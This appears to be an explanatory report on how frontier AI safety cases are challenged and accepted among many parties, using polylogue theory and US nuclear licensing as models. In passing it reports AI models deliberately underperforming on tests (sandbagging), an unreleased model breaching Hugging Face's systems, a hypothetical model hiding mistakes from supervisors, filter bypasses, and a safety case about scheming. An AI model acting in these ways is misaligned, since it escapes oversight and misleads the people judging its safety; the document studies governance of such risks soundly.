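# Review and adjudication of frontier AI safety cases among many parties

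## Safety cases and who accepts them today

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Companies in nuclear power, aviation and other hazardous industries write safety cases before major decisions, such as whether to build a plant. AI developers, governments and academics have taken up the idea for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Besides the developer who writes it, a frontier AI safety case concerns outside testers, government institutes, the company's own staff and the public affected by the result. Which of them may question the case, and who makes the final decision on it, is still largely unsettled.

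*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the method to sectors such as energy and petrochemicals, where assurance once meant following product design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics doubted that following rules made companies examine the safety of their own systems. With a safety case, a system is presumed unsafe until the developer argues convincingly that it is safe. A checklist of good practices or a set of test results is not enough on its own. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical research on whether the method works. They found that practitioners mostly approve of it, while critics think it creates false assurance because a good safety case is hard to write and hard to review.

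### The parts of a safety case

A case has a scope (the system and the conditions of its use), an objective, an argument and evidence. The argument is a hierarchy of claims that together imply that the system meets the objective. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI model that anyone with a free account can reach. Their objective is numerical: the chance that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths must stay below one in ten million per year. The top claim is that the system is not capable enough to cause such harm even if it tries, which they call an inability argument. The developer breaks this claim down into capability "red lines" and offers evidence that the model crosses none of them. Filled in for one hazard, biological weapons, the case might run like this:

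| Claim | Evidence | A reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| The red lines cover every capability an attacker would need from the model | Record of expert consultation, with names and methods | The experts missed a route to a weapon |
| The model stays below each red line | Test results and a report from outside red-teamers, who attack the system to find its flaws | The model did worse on the tests than it could have |
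| It will stay below them after foreseeable improvements | Forecast of a year's gains from better prompting and tools | New tools overtake the forecast within months |

The right-hand column lists defeaters. In argumentation theory, a defeater is a reason to think a claim is false (rebutting), to doubt its evidence (undermining), or to accept the evidence but doubt that the claim follows from it (undercutting). A model performing poorly on purpose is an undermining defeater that developers take seriously. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's main policy on severe risks, has a research category for it called "sandbagging".

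Small doubts matter a great deal when the objective is so strict. Suppose the developer is 95 per cent sure that the whole argument is sound. The total risk is then at least 0.05 × r, where r is the yearly chance of disaster if the argument is unsound. To keep the total under one in ten million, the developer must separately show that r is under two in a million (10⁻⁷ ÷ 0.05 = 2 × 10⁻⁶).

A defeater can also refute one claim in a safety case without refuting the top-level claim. In October 2026 the biosecurity group SecureBio tested an early variant of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with its outer biological filters switched off. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) states that the bare model rarely refused requests about evading screening. OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused every request on that task. Variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout,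 so the finding revealed a weakness in one layer of defence but not in the product as a whole.

Inability arguments are becoming unavailable for frontier models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, concludes that the company's Astra model meets its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. The model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A safety case for such a model has to rest on safeguards or on the model's behaviour, and both are harder to establish than a model's failure on a capability test.

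### Risk reports and system cards

Developers publish most of their information about model safety in risk reports or system cards. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Much of the report matches a safety case, because the company describes how a catastrophe could come about, what tests it ran, which safeguards exist and how much risk remains.

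A safety case must conclude that the system is safe enough, whereas Anthropic undertakes to explain in its Risk Reports whether the benefits justify the risks. If it judges the risk from the whole industry to be high, it may argue partly from how little its own models add. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, points out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company can therefore signal that industry-wide risk is unacceptably high and still proceed. A safety case also covers only one system, while a Risk Report covers all the models the company has publicly deployed at a given date, and some internal ones.

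A system card accompanies a model at launch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals), hallucinations, alignment and monitorability, test by test. It gives readers plenty of evidence but leaves them to assemble much of the argument. OpenAI's nearest counterpart to a safety case is the Safeguards Report, which goes to an internal committee. It maps each way that severe harm could occur to the safeguards against it, and assesses how well they work and what risk remains. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), written to meet Californian and European law, comes closer than most such documents to stating defeaters, because it also commits the company to recording why it finds the remaining risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification would no longer hold.

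In its February update, Google DeepMind (2025) defined a safety case as an assessable argument that the company has reduced the severe risks tied to a model's "critical capability levels" to an acceptable level.

### What acceptance is

A decision-maker accepts a safety case by treating it as good enough to act on. A full description of an acceptance includes who accepts the case, the decision being made, the standard applied and the effect. At OpenAI, for example, the chief executive or a delegate decides whether to accept the case and deploy a model with "High" capability. The standard is that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and the effect of acceptance is that the model may launch. A case that is good enough for a trial among the company's own engineers may not be good enough for a public release, because the decision and its consequences are different.

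Accepting a safety case means basing a decision on it, which is different from being persuaded by it. People often act on propositions they do not believe. OpenAI, for example, reports that it has treated models as having crossed a danger threshold without direct evidence that they had, because it could not rule this out. Conversely, an outside researcher may find a case wholly convincing but not accept it in this sense, because they have no decision to make.

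A safety case can be accepted and still be wrong. OpenAI acted as though its research environments were secure enough for testing its unreleased models, but they were not, and one of those models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company then tightened its monitoring and introduced safeguards earlier in development.

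### The two-party model

Most theories of how arguments come to be accepted begin with two people. A proponent defends a claim and an opponent questions it, in what argumentation theorists call a persuasion dialogue. Each has a list of commitments, which are the statements they have asserted or conceded and not withdrawn. At the start, the disputed claim is on only the proponent's list. The two take turns to assert, ask for reasons, give reasons, concede or withdraw. The proponent wins if the opponent concedes the claim, and the opponent wins if the proponent withdraws it.

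A developer might claim that its model cannot help a novice make a pathogen. An opponent asks why, and the developer cites test results. The opponent objects that the model may have deliberately underperformed, so the developer tests a version trained to perform as well as it can and gets the same result. If the opponent concedes that the tests are sound and that the claim follows from them, the dispute is over.

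The model describes cross-examination well and explains why a case improves when somebody attacks it. However, its result depends only on the two lists. An opponent who never concedes can keep the dialogue open forever, but a launch has a date, and whoever makes the decision on that date has no part in the model's dialogue. Even a chief executive who acts as the opponent and questions the safety team can approve a launch with objections unanswered, or refuse one after losing every exchange, because the authority to decide comes from the office, which the model leaves out.

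People who are bound by the result but took no part in the argument are also missing. Residents of a city exposed to a biological attack, for example, have no list of commitments. If the opponent concedes too easily, out of friendship or ignorance, or because the developer blacked out the decisive page, the residents' objection is lost too. Adding more speakers does not fix this by itself, since the parties may each defend a different position (a polylogue), and someone must still apply the rules about who must prove what.

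### Who accepts the risk inside the developers

Anthropic's own experts draft the Risk Report and collect criticism from inside the company and usually from some trusted outsiders. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated staff member, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company will do, which Anthropic calls "the ultimate determination". The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps choose the board, learn of the decision afterwards. Their approval is needed only when the argument relies heavily on the risk that other developers' models pose anyway.

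Anthropic requires outside review of any report that both covers models past the company's threshold for automated AI research and omits information readers need to judge its conclusions. The company's Trust can demand a review in other cases and must approve the reviewers. Anthropic gave it these powers in April (Anthropic, 2026). The reviewers publish their disagreements but have no veto.

OpenAI separates advice from decision more sharply. Its Safety Advisory Group reads the reports, judges the remaining risk and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and accepts the risk. Leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and may decide without the group. OpenAI says the group has no ability to "filibuster". The board can reverse a decision. For EU purposes, the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited oversees the risk.

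These rules date from April 2025, and OpenAI is revising them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, announced that the company would develop the framework further. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, reports that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team and moved the work to other groups. Still, OpenAI rated Astra under the existing framework in September, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, keeps the High and Critical levels.

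Google has published less detail about who decides. Under Google DeepMind's 2025 description, "the appropriate corporate governance body" reviews the safety case, and a model goes to general release only if that body approves. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the company later extended such reviews to large internal rollouts of models at certain capability levels. Google (2026) names a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind that approves model releases, which may well be the same body. The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is 3.1, from April. An outside commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes its stricter security standard but calls its new governance section thin and too reliant on internal judgement.

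At all three companies, the developer that argues its system is safe also decides whether that argument is adequate. The developer writes the standard too, and at Anthropic and OpenAI, rivals' conduct can change what that standard requires. One advantage of this arrangement is that the developer knows the system best. Developers can also restrain themselves. In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement-learning training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, but it also set the criteria for resuming. Anthropic itself writes that it would probably be best for third parties to determine which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and which of those arguments are adequate.

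### The parties

Five kinds of party have a stake in a frontier AI safety case, and they differ first in what they can see. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the launch, and published a summary on December 2. OpenAI announced in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company, under protocols that cover disputes and publication. METR has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. At least 200 Anthropic employees receive the full Risk Report, and OpenAI employees may ask for a summary of test results and of the advisory group's recommendation.

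| Party | What it can see | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model, its training records and the full report | Write the case, answer challenges and decide |
| Third-party evaluator (an organisation outside both developer and government) | What the developer grants, sometimes including versions without safeguards | Test, report flaws before launch and publish within confidentiality limits |
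| Government AI institute, such as the UK AI Security Institute or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Models that developers share, often before release | Test and advise, with no vote in Anthropic's or OpenAI's own procedure |
| Independent researcher or employee | The researcher: public documents and released models. The employee: some internal reports | Publish criticism, or report a breach of policy inside the company |
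| Public | System cards, redacted reports and the press | Object, campaign, vote or stop using the product |

Of the parties in this table, only the developer can both see the whole case and act on it. This leaves three questions open: who may challenge a safety case and require an answer, how a dispute ends when neither side concedes, and what makes an acceptance legitimate to people who disagree with it or were not consulted.

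## Disputes among more than two parties

A developer, an outside evaluator and a government institute can read the same safety case and each want something different done with the model. Argumentation theorists call this kind of dispute a polylogue. The philosopher Marcin Lewiński and the communication scholar Mark Aakhus have spent more than a decade developing a theory of polylogues. They complain that their field keeps describing disagreements as having two sides, for and against, even when the analysts themselves have identified more.

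### What makes a dispute a polylogue

*Advancing Polylogical Analysis of Large-Scale Argumentation* (Aakhus and Lewiński, 2016) defines an argumentative polylogue as a discussion in which several parties defend distinct positions. The number of speakers does not matter, so three hundred members of a parliament who each speak for one of two political parties with consistent programmes are having a two-party argument, while three friends who want to eat at three different restaurants are having a polylogue.

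The number of possible positions in a dispute depends on the question. "Is this model safe enough to release?" has only two answers, so if one is wrong the other is right. "What should the company do with this model?" has many possible answers, and all those proposed so far may be wrong, so refuting one proposal does not establish another. A safety case answers a yes-or-no question, but the people who must act on it usually face an open one.

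*Polylogical fallacies* (Lewiński, 2013) shows the difference with three people choosing a flight. One proposes an American Airlines flight that takes 16 hours and costs €800. Another finds a British Airways flight that takes 14 hours for the same price, which would settle the matter if only those two were arguing. But the third has found an Air Canada flight that takes 12 hours, also for €800, so the British Airways flight loses by the same standard that favored it over the American Airlines one.

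*Argumentation in Complex Communication* (Lewiński and Aakhus, 2023) describes a polylogue by its players (the parties), the positions they defend, and the places where they argue. A place, or venue, might be a courtroom, a private meeting or a newspaper. Each venue has rules and expectations about who may speak and what counts as relevant, so the parties also argue about the venue itself. They look for the most favourable one (venue shopping), try to change a venue's rules, or create a new venue. OpenAI's embedded assessments, which have their own protocols for disputes and publication, are a new venue in this sense. Greek and Roman rhetoricians recognised an objection to the time or place of a trial as a line of defence, but ranked it last.

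### Reducing many parties to two

Analysts usually fit a polylogue into the two-party model by merging everybody into two camps or by splitting the dispute into pairs and judging each pair separately. Lewiński and Aakhus (2014), in *Argumentative Polylogues in a Dialectical Framework*, examine both methods using the example of an academic committee choosing a researcher of the year. Five members defend three positions. Members A and D both argue against C but also disagree with each other.

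Suppose that on a prize committee, C supports an economist, A a chemist and D a historian. An analyst who divides the committee into supporters and opponents of the economist puts A and D on the same side. If that side wins, the committee still has no prizewinner. A's best argument against the economist, perhaps that the economist has published too little, may count just as heavily against D's historian.

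Splitting the committee into pairs makes the quarrel between A and D visible again. However, it treats a single meeting, where everyone hears everything, as separate conversations. A could tell C that the prize should go to the most cited candidate, then tell D that citations are a poor measure of quality, and each exchange might look sound on its own.

Some theorists defend splitting a dispute among many parties into two-sided exchanges. *Monologue, dilogue or polylogue* (Lewiński 2011) recounts a disagreement about this between the logician Bonevac and van Rees, a defender of pragma-dialectics, a leading two-party theory of argument. Bonevac held that someone who defends a position against several opponents must do more than satisfy each of them in turn. Van Rees replied that analysts can usefully split such a discussion. Criminal trials seem to support van Rees, since an analyst can describe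 one as two discussions, the prosecution with the judge and the defence with the judge, but a trial has a yes-or-no question and a judge, which not every dispute has.

Lewiński tests the method on an invented budget debate. A centre-left minority government proposes spending cuts and tax rises. Left-wing parties say there are too many cuts and too few tax rises, and a centre-right party says the reverse. The government needs only the centre-right, so it answers only that party, pointing to a 5 per cent pay cut for all public workers and a very small rise in VAT. The centre-right abstains and the budget passes. The government's reply was relevant and successful in its exchange with the centre-right, but it evaded the left's objection, and two-party theories count such evasion as a fallacy.

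The government could instead have told the left that the cuts were small and the VAT rise was big enough. It would then have contradicted itself in front of the whole parliament. This would not have broken the rules of pragma-dialectics, which do not require an arguer to be consistent from one discussion to another.

Comparing parties in pairs may also fail to produce an overall winner, even if each pair has a clear result. For example, the left could defeat the government in argument, the government could defeat the centre-right, and the centre-right could defeat the left. When someone asked Lewiński at a 2013 conference whether A must beat C if A beats B and B beats C, the answer was no, according to The Non Sequitur's *OSSA Day 1*, a blog report of the talk.

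### Shell in Nigeria and the oil trains

Aakhus and Lewiński have applied the theory to two real controversies. In November 1995 Royal Dutch Shell published an advertorial, a paid page written like an article, in major newspapers around the world. Campaigners had accused the company of complicity in the death of Ken Saro-Wiwa, a Nigerian dissident and environmental activist. The pragma-dialecticians van Eemeren and Houtlosser identified three parties, Shell, the campaigners and a supposedly neutral public, and saw that Shell was trying to separate the public from the campaigners. But van Eemeren's later reconstruction of the argument put the public and the campaigners under the same heading, "Opponents", which hides Shell's attempt to separate them.

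Another analyst, Tindale, added Shell's investors, whom the company needed to convince that it would stay in Nigeria. Aakhus and Lewiński go further and separate the question of blame from the question of what Shell should do next:

| Party | Is Shell to blame? | What should Shell do? |
|---|---|---|
| Shell | No | Carry on as before |
| Environmental campaigners | Yes | Leave Nigeria |
| Worried investors | Undecided | Stay, but change how it does business |
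| Some Nigerians | Yes | Stay, and serve citizens rather than the government |
| Rival oil companies | They would like to see it cleared | Leave Nigeria |

Campaigners and rival companies both want Shell to leave, but they disagree about blame because the rivals could face similar accusations. Aakhus and Lewiński inferred several of these positions from each group's interests, without asking the groups. The table therefore shows which positions were available but is weaker evidence of who held them.

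Shell's choice of place mattered too, because nobody could interrupt it on a page it had paid for. The company also used the page to shift from answering the accusation that it supported Nigeria's military regime to discussing policy, as if the issue were what a company in its situation ought to do.

The other controversy concerns fracking, a method of extracting oil and gas from shale rock. American oil companies fracked in areas without pipelines and sent the oil by rail, so shipments rose from 9,500 carloads in 2008 to about 400,000 in 2013. On December 30, 2013, an oil train hit a derailed grain train near Casselton, North Dakota, and exploded. Aakhus and Lewiński analyse a *New York Times* article about the accident, which opens by setting "producers" against "critics".

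The article later describes a much messier dispute over tank cars. The railway companies wanted the cars improved or "aggressively phased out". The cars' owners, who belong to the same industry, said the existing cars gave substantial protection and proposed minor changes over ten years. Federal safety officials had warned for more than two decades that the cars were unfit for flammable cargo. North Dakota's governor wanted better cars first, whereas many residents of Casselton wanted less oil production and slower trains. Everyone except the car owners could be counted as a critic of the cars, but the railway companies wanted safer cars partly so that the oil business could keep growing, which is the opposite of what the residents wanted.

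The parties also met in different places. Railway executives met privately with the transportation secretary and federal regulators, and promised to consider slower trains and different routes. After that meeting, an oil industry association agreed to share test data it had regarded as proprietary. Residents talked in a coffee shop, Kerry's Kitchen. Only the people at the private meeting could commit the railways to anything, although a reporter carried the residents' views to a national audience.

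This analysis rests on one newspaper article, so it has the same gaps. For instance, the reporters do not mention environmental groups, which were among the main opponents of fracking. Anyone who maps a dispute over an AI model from the developer's system card alone also risks leaving out parties.

### Five parties and one model

Consider an invented model that is unusually good at biology. Its developer has written a safety case for releasing it to everyone. Five parties have a view on what should happen:

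| Party | What it wants | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Release to everyone | Filters stopped almost every dangerous request in testing |
| Outside evaluator | Release with limits | Skilled attackers got past the filters, so only vetted customers should have access |
| Patients' association | Release with limits | Hospitals need the model now, and vetting would not shut them out |
| Government institute | Internal use only | Criminals could steal a vetted customer's account |
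| Independent researcher | Halt all use | The model hid mistakes from its supervisors, so it is dangerous inside the company too |

Four of the five parties say the developer has not shown that a general release is safe. One of the four, the patients' association, does not need a general release and takes the evaluator's word about the filters. Their agreement rules out general release, but they do not all agree on what should happen instead. The independent researcher rejects internal use because it is acceptable only if the model behaves well inside the company, and the researcher denies that it does. The government institute rejects a halt because it thinks engineers need a running model to test repairs to the filters. If the researcher had to choose between internal use and a limited release, the limited release might even look better, because outsiders would at least see the model's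 failures.

On the open question of what to do, two of the five parties, the evaluator and the patients' association, support limited release, and every other option has one supporter. The parties have not agreed on a voting rule that would settle whether two is enough. Lewiński counts people as a single party only as long as they argue consistently for the same position, and these two may disagree as soon as somebody asks whether a small rural clinic should pass the vetting.

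Splitting the dispute into pairs would let the developer tell one party something that seems to conflict with what it tells another. It might tell the evaluator that the model adds little to what a trained biologist can find in textbooks, and tell the patients' association that the model solves problems trained biologists cannot. Either statement could persuade the person who hears it. The developer needs to explain how both can be true, but only someone who follows both conversations will ask it to.

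If the dispute instead begins as a confidential review, the developer, the evaluator and the institute can all examine the test records. The researcher and the patients' association do not know that the review is happening, so they cannot respond to anything said in it.

Suppose the researcher then takes the story to a newspaper. The researcher and the association can now speak to millions of people. If the developer tells the reporter that the filters stopped almost every dangerous request, the evaluator is the party best able to reply, because it knows exactly how attackers beat the filters. But it has signed a confidentiality agreement, so it has to keep quiet.

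If instead a regulator asks a court to block the release, the developer and the regulator become the two sides. The evaluator may testify if either side calls it, and the judge may be able to order the developer to produce the test records. But the court considers only whether this release would break the law, so it probably won't discuss the researcher's proposal to halt internal use. The judge can also end the case without persuading anyone, which nobody at the review or the newspaper could do.

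### Mistakes that involve a third party

Lewiński argues that some bad arguments are easiest to understand when more than two parties are present. One is the false dilemma, in which a speaker presents two options as if there were no others. In Egypt's 2012 presidential election, the Islamist Mohamed Morsi and Ahmed Shafiq, an official of the old regime, each described the choice as between the two of them. This left out Hamdeen Sabahy, who opposed both the old regime and Islamist rule. Lewiński argues that the two-way framing is wrong because it prevents Sabahy from putting forward his position, which every party should be free to do.

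A tank car owner in the oil-train dispute would have made the same mistake by saying that the country must either accept the existing cars or stop moving oil by rail, because other participants had already suggested stronger cars, lower speeds and new routes.

A collateral straw man occurs when a speaker answers one opponent by attacking what a different opponent said. In an exchange that Lewiński invented, Shafiq accuses Sabahy of wanting an Islamic order, when it was Morsi who had called for one. In the dispute over the biology model, the developer would do this by telling the government institute that a halt would stop all work on the filters, when the institute never asked for a halt. An ordinary straw man distorts what somebody said, but here the developer describes a real position accurately and attributes it to the wrong party. Listeners who remember hearing the position may not notice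 that it came from someone else.

Cathal Woods, who commented on Lewiński's paper, objected that explaining a false dilemma doesn't require a theory of many parties, or even of two. In Woods's view, it is an argument with the false premise that there are only two options, and a person can make that mistake alone. In *Response to my commentator* (2013), Lewiński answered that experts in the subject should check the premises, since an argumentation theorist can find fallacies in a nuclear physicist's paper without being able to judge whether the physicist has listed every possibility.

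Woods is surely right that somebody working alone can overlook an option, but Lewiński's account is more useful as a rule for running a review, because a chair who knows no biology can still notice that one party's proposal has disappeared from the agenda and put it back.

### How many alternatives must an argument defeat?

Lewiński and Aakhus turn this into a general standard in *Normative Evaluation of Polylogues*, a chapter of their book. Arguing for a position always means arguing against its rivals, so a party must show that its position is the best of those available. In a good polylogue, the participants explore all the relevant alternatives.

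In a review of *Argumentation in Complex Communication*, the philosophers Aikin and Grosu (2025) use a drink to illustrate how the strength of evidence depends on the alternatives being considered. Someone at lunch has a tall glass of light brown liquid with ice and lemon. If the menu offers water, cola, hot tea and iced tea, the drink is almost certainly iced tea. If the menu also has Long Island Iced Tea, a cocktail that looks the same, the drink's appearance is no longer enough to identify it. Similarly, a failed capability test is weaker evidence that a model lacks the capability if the model might have underperformed deliberately.

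Aikin and Grosu like the approach but see two problems with it. One is that reasons become fragile. For example, Marjorie wakes at 2 a.m., sees Colin brushing his teeth and concludes that he came home late. The next morning, Colin suggests that she dreamt it. If every new alternative counts, Colin can defeat good evidence just by thinking one up, and a critic could do the same to a safety case. Somebody has to decide which alternatives are relevant, and that depends partly on who is entitled to raise them.

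The other problem is that the winning option may have beaten only weak alternatives. Most people can work out by elimination which of New York City, Amsterdam, São Paulo and Whitehorse is the capital of Yukon, but only because the list happens to include it. This second problem is more serious for safety cases. Limited release could look better than general release, internal use and a halt on the arguments the parties happen to offer and still carry more risk than the safety case allows, so comparing options cannot replace the test against a fixed standard.

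### What the theory leaves open

A reviewer who wants to know whether one argument holds up may not need a multi-party analysis. For example, one proponent and one capable critic can work through whether a set of test results supports the claim that a model cannot help build a weapon, and the answer does not depend on how many parties are involved. Aakhus and Lewiński largely agree. They write that two-party assumptions "might suffice" for judging a single argument or one arguer's moves, and that two-party analysis is even necessary for particular clashes within a larger dispute. But they deny that a collection of such judgements adds up to an account of the whole controversy.

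This suggests that reviewers of a safety case can test each claim and each piece of evidence in two-party exchanges, like the cross-examinations in the previous section. The parties need the wider theory when they move from the claims to a decision about the model, because they are then comparing several courses of action.

The theory does not provide a rule for ending the dispute. Lewiński asked in 2011 whether the winner of a polylogue must defeat one opponent or all of them, and left the question open. Five years later, Aakhus and Lewiński wrote that they had still not resolved how to judge the rationality of a polylogue. Under the standard in their book, the participants must explore every relevant alternative satisfactorily, but in the dispute over the biology model, the developer would say they had done so long ago, while the independent researcher would say they had barely started.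 Lewiński and Aakhus do point out that judges, juries and appeal courts can make a lawsuit reasonable even though plaintiff and defendant almost never persuade each other. A lawsuit ends because someone other than the two sides has the authority to decide it.

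## Who may challenge a safety case

Most courts restrict who may bring a dispute, and lawyers call the right to bring one standing. A person has standing to challenge a safety case if someone else must answer or decide the challenge. Anyone can post on social media that a model is dangerous, but doing so does not give them standing, because the developer can ignore the post.

A challenger might have any of four entitlements, and many people have some without the others:

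| Entitlement | What it requires of others |
|---|---|
| To object | Nobody may punish the challenger for objecting in good faith |
| To see the evidence | Whoever holds the relevant records must share them |
| To receive a reasoned answer | The developer must respond to the substance of the objection |
| To force a decision | Somebody with authority must rule on the objection |

Only the last two amount to standing. The first two make a challenge possible and well informed, but an evaluator who has read every test record may still have no right to a reply. A reply is also weaker than a decision, because a developer can reply carefully to an objection, reject it and launch the model immediately.

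### Possible grounds for standing

The most familiar ground for challenging a safety case is being affected by the decision it supports. The political scientist Robert Dahl argued in *After the Revolution?* (1970) that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have a right to take part in that government. The same reasoning applies to a company whose product could harm people who never agreed to the risk.

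A farmer in Malawi who has never used a chatbot could die if a frontier model helped a terrorist start a pandemic. The farmer's claim to a say in the model's safety case is at least as good as that of a paying customer in California, who gets some benefit in exchange for the risk. Everyone else on Earth could make the same claim. The philosopher Robert Goodin reached a similar result for democracy in general in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). Nobody can tell whom a decision will affect before knowing the options and which one will win, so Goodin concluded that the principle of giving a say to everyone affected has to cover everyone who might possibly be affected, which is nearly everybody.

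Everyone could have the right to object to a safety case, with a right to a decision only if the objection is new, specific and relevant. Reviewing every challenge separately would be unworkable. If one person in a million challenged a safety case, the developer would receive about 8,000 challenges, and a reviewer who spent a working day on each would need about 35 years. But challenges that raise the same objection can be answered together. If 5,000 of the 8,000 challengers said that the filters are easy to bypass, one good answer would be enough for all of them.

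Expertise is a second possible ground for deciding who may challenge a safety case, but requiring it can exclude strong challenges. Suppose a famous professor of computer science writes, without giving reasons, that a safety case is weak, and a teenager with no qualifications finds a prompt that gets past the model's filters every time. A rule that admits only experts would allow the professor's challenge and exclude the teenager's, even though the teenager's is better. Judging whether the prompt reveals anything dangerous still takes expertise, but someone other than the challenger can provide it.

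Challenges based on inside knowledge are harder to handle. An engineer might have evidence that the developer ran half of its safety tests on the wrong version of the model. Revealing it could breach a confidentiality agreement, and outsiders could not check the accusation without the company's records. The engineer needs protection and someone independent who can inspect those records. Whistleblower laws provide both in some places.

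Some challengers claim to represent the public. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without key safety information. Google had promised at an international summit in 2024 to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). PauseAI, the campaign group that published the letter, acknowledges in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* that these commitments were voluntary.

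Lawmakers have a better claim to speak for the public than a campaign group does, but the 60 who signed the open letter did not speak for Parliament or for Gemini's users in other countries. The letter also used none of Parliament's powers, whereas a parliamentary committee could have called DeepMind's managers as witnesses. Being lawmakers brought the signatories publicity, but it would have given them standing only if they had acted through a body that could require an answer.

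### Nuclear licensing hearings

When a company applies for a reactor licence in the United States, people whose interests the licence may affect can ask the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for a hearing. They must show standing and submit at least one admissible "contention", a specific point they want the hearing to settle. The detailed test is in section 2.309 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and eCFR's *Subpart C—Rules of General Applicability* gives the text as of July 2026.

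To show standing, petitioners state their legal right to take part, their property, financial or other interests, and how the decision could affect those interests. In reactor cases, licensing boards have generally presumed that people living within about 50 miles of the reactor have standing. A state, local government or federally recognised tribe does not have to prove standing if the reactor lies within its boundaries, though it still needs an admissible contention.

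Suppose a dairy farmer lives 12 miles from the site of a proposed reactor. "Nuclear power is dangerous" would not be an admissible contention. One about flooding might be:

| What the rule requires | The farmer's contention |
|---|---|
| A specific issue of law or fact | The applicant's flood estimate is too low |
| A brief explanation of its basis | The estimate leaves out a flood in 1936 |
| An issue within the scope of the proceeding | The application covers this reactor on this site |
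| An issue material to a finding the NRC must make | The NRC must find that the reactor can withstand floods |
| Supporting facts or expert opinion, with sources | County records and a statement from a hydrologist |
| A genuine dispute with particular parts of the application | The safety report gives a maximum of five metres, but the records show six |

The farmer does not have to prove at this stage that the reactor would flood. If the board admits the contention, the farmer becomes a party and the board must eventually rule on it. Petitioners who want to raise the same contention must choose one representative for it, so they do not each need a separate hearing.

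A hydrologist who lives 1,000 miles away would probably lack standing. Once another petitioner has secured a hearing, though, the board may admit the hydrologist at its discretion. It weighs how much the hydrologist would help build a sound record against the risk of delay and of widening the dispute. The NRC can also set up a procedure for would-be petitioners to see sensitive documents they need to write a contention. A similar procedure would help people who want to challenge a redacted risk report.

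Critics complain that this test shuts people out. *NRC guts mandatory sufficiency hearings for Reactor Licensing*, from the watchdog group Three Mile Island Alert, objects that the NRC can dismiss a hearing request on procedural grounds. The group adds that since June 2026 the NRC has held its separate mandatory hearing 30 days after accepting an application for review, before its staff have assessed safety, and that this hearing produces no findings. The contested hearing therefore matters more to anyone who wants a ruling on safety. The farmer must also find a hydrologist before getting access to most of the applicant's files. The Union of Concerned Scientists challenged the contention rule in court partly for this reason, and lost in 1990.

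Defenders of such a test reply that hearings without one become long and unfocused. In a history of the rule, the NRC says that hearings grew longer after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and that it tightened the requirements for contentions to prevent "intervention abuses". By contrast, it had loosened its rules on standing, under which it can choose to admit more people than the law requires.

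The NRC has now shortened the process without changing either test. Under a rule effective December 3, 2026, petitioners have 60 days to request a hearing in complex cases, but only 45 or 30 in simpler ones. The NRC's chairman, Ho K. Nieh, said the rule "preserves public participation while making the hearing process more efficient" (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases*, 2026). *The NRC Put a Clock on Reactor Hearings* (Gayed, 2026), an investor newsletter, reports that the agency dropped a proposal to make petitioners submit more of their argument up front. The farmer would still have 60 days if the reactor's design had not already been approved. But people living near an existing plant could have only 30 days to find an expert if its owner applied for a small increase in power.

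Gayed also reports that the NRC expects hearing requests in 15 proceedings a year. It expects to grant requests in about 60 per cent of these, or nine, and expects about five to reach a hearing on the evidence. A 60 per cent success rate suggests that the NRC does not shut challengers out, although it excludes anyone who never applied because they could not afford an expert. The NRC also estimates that contested cases under the old rules cost all sides together $59.9 million a year, so the concern about delay has some basis.

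For frontier AI, the contention test used by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) looks more useful than its standing test. Standing can depend on living within 50 miles of a reactor, and a model has no equivalent area, but a reviewer can still ask which claim a challenger disputes and on what evidence. Materiality is harder to establish because a frontier developer mostly chooses for itself what it has to show, whereas a challenger in a nuclear case can point to a finding that the NRC must make before it issues a licence.

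### An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In May 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model was unable to cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend). Eleven months later, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala et al., 2026) challenged it in detail.

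DeepMind's argument has two steps. First, a misaligned model would need two abilities to cause severe harm: stealth as good as that of the most skilled humans, and basic situational awareness (roughly, knowing what it is and where it is running). Second, Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities, according to five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. If both steps are true, the model could not cause severe harm even if it were misaligned, so a challenger has to dispute the list of necessary abilities or the tests.

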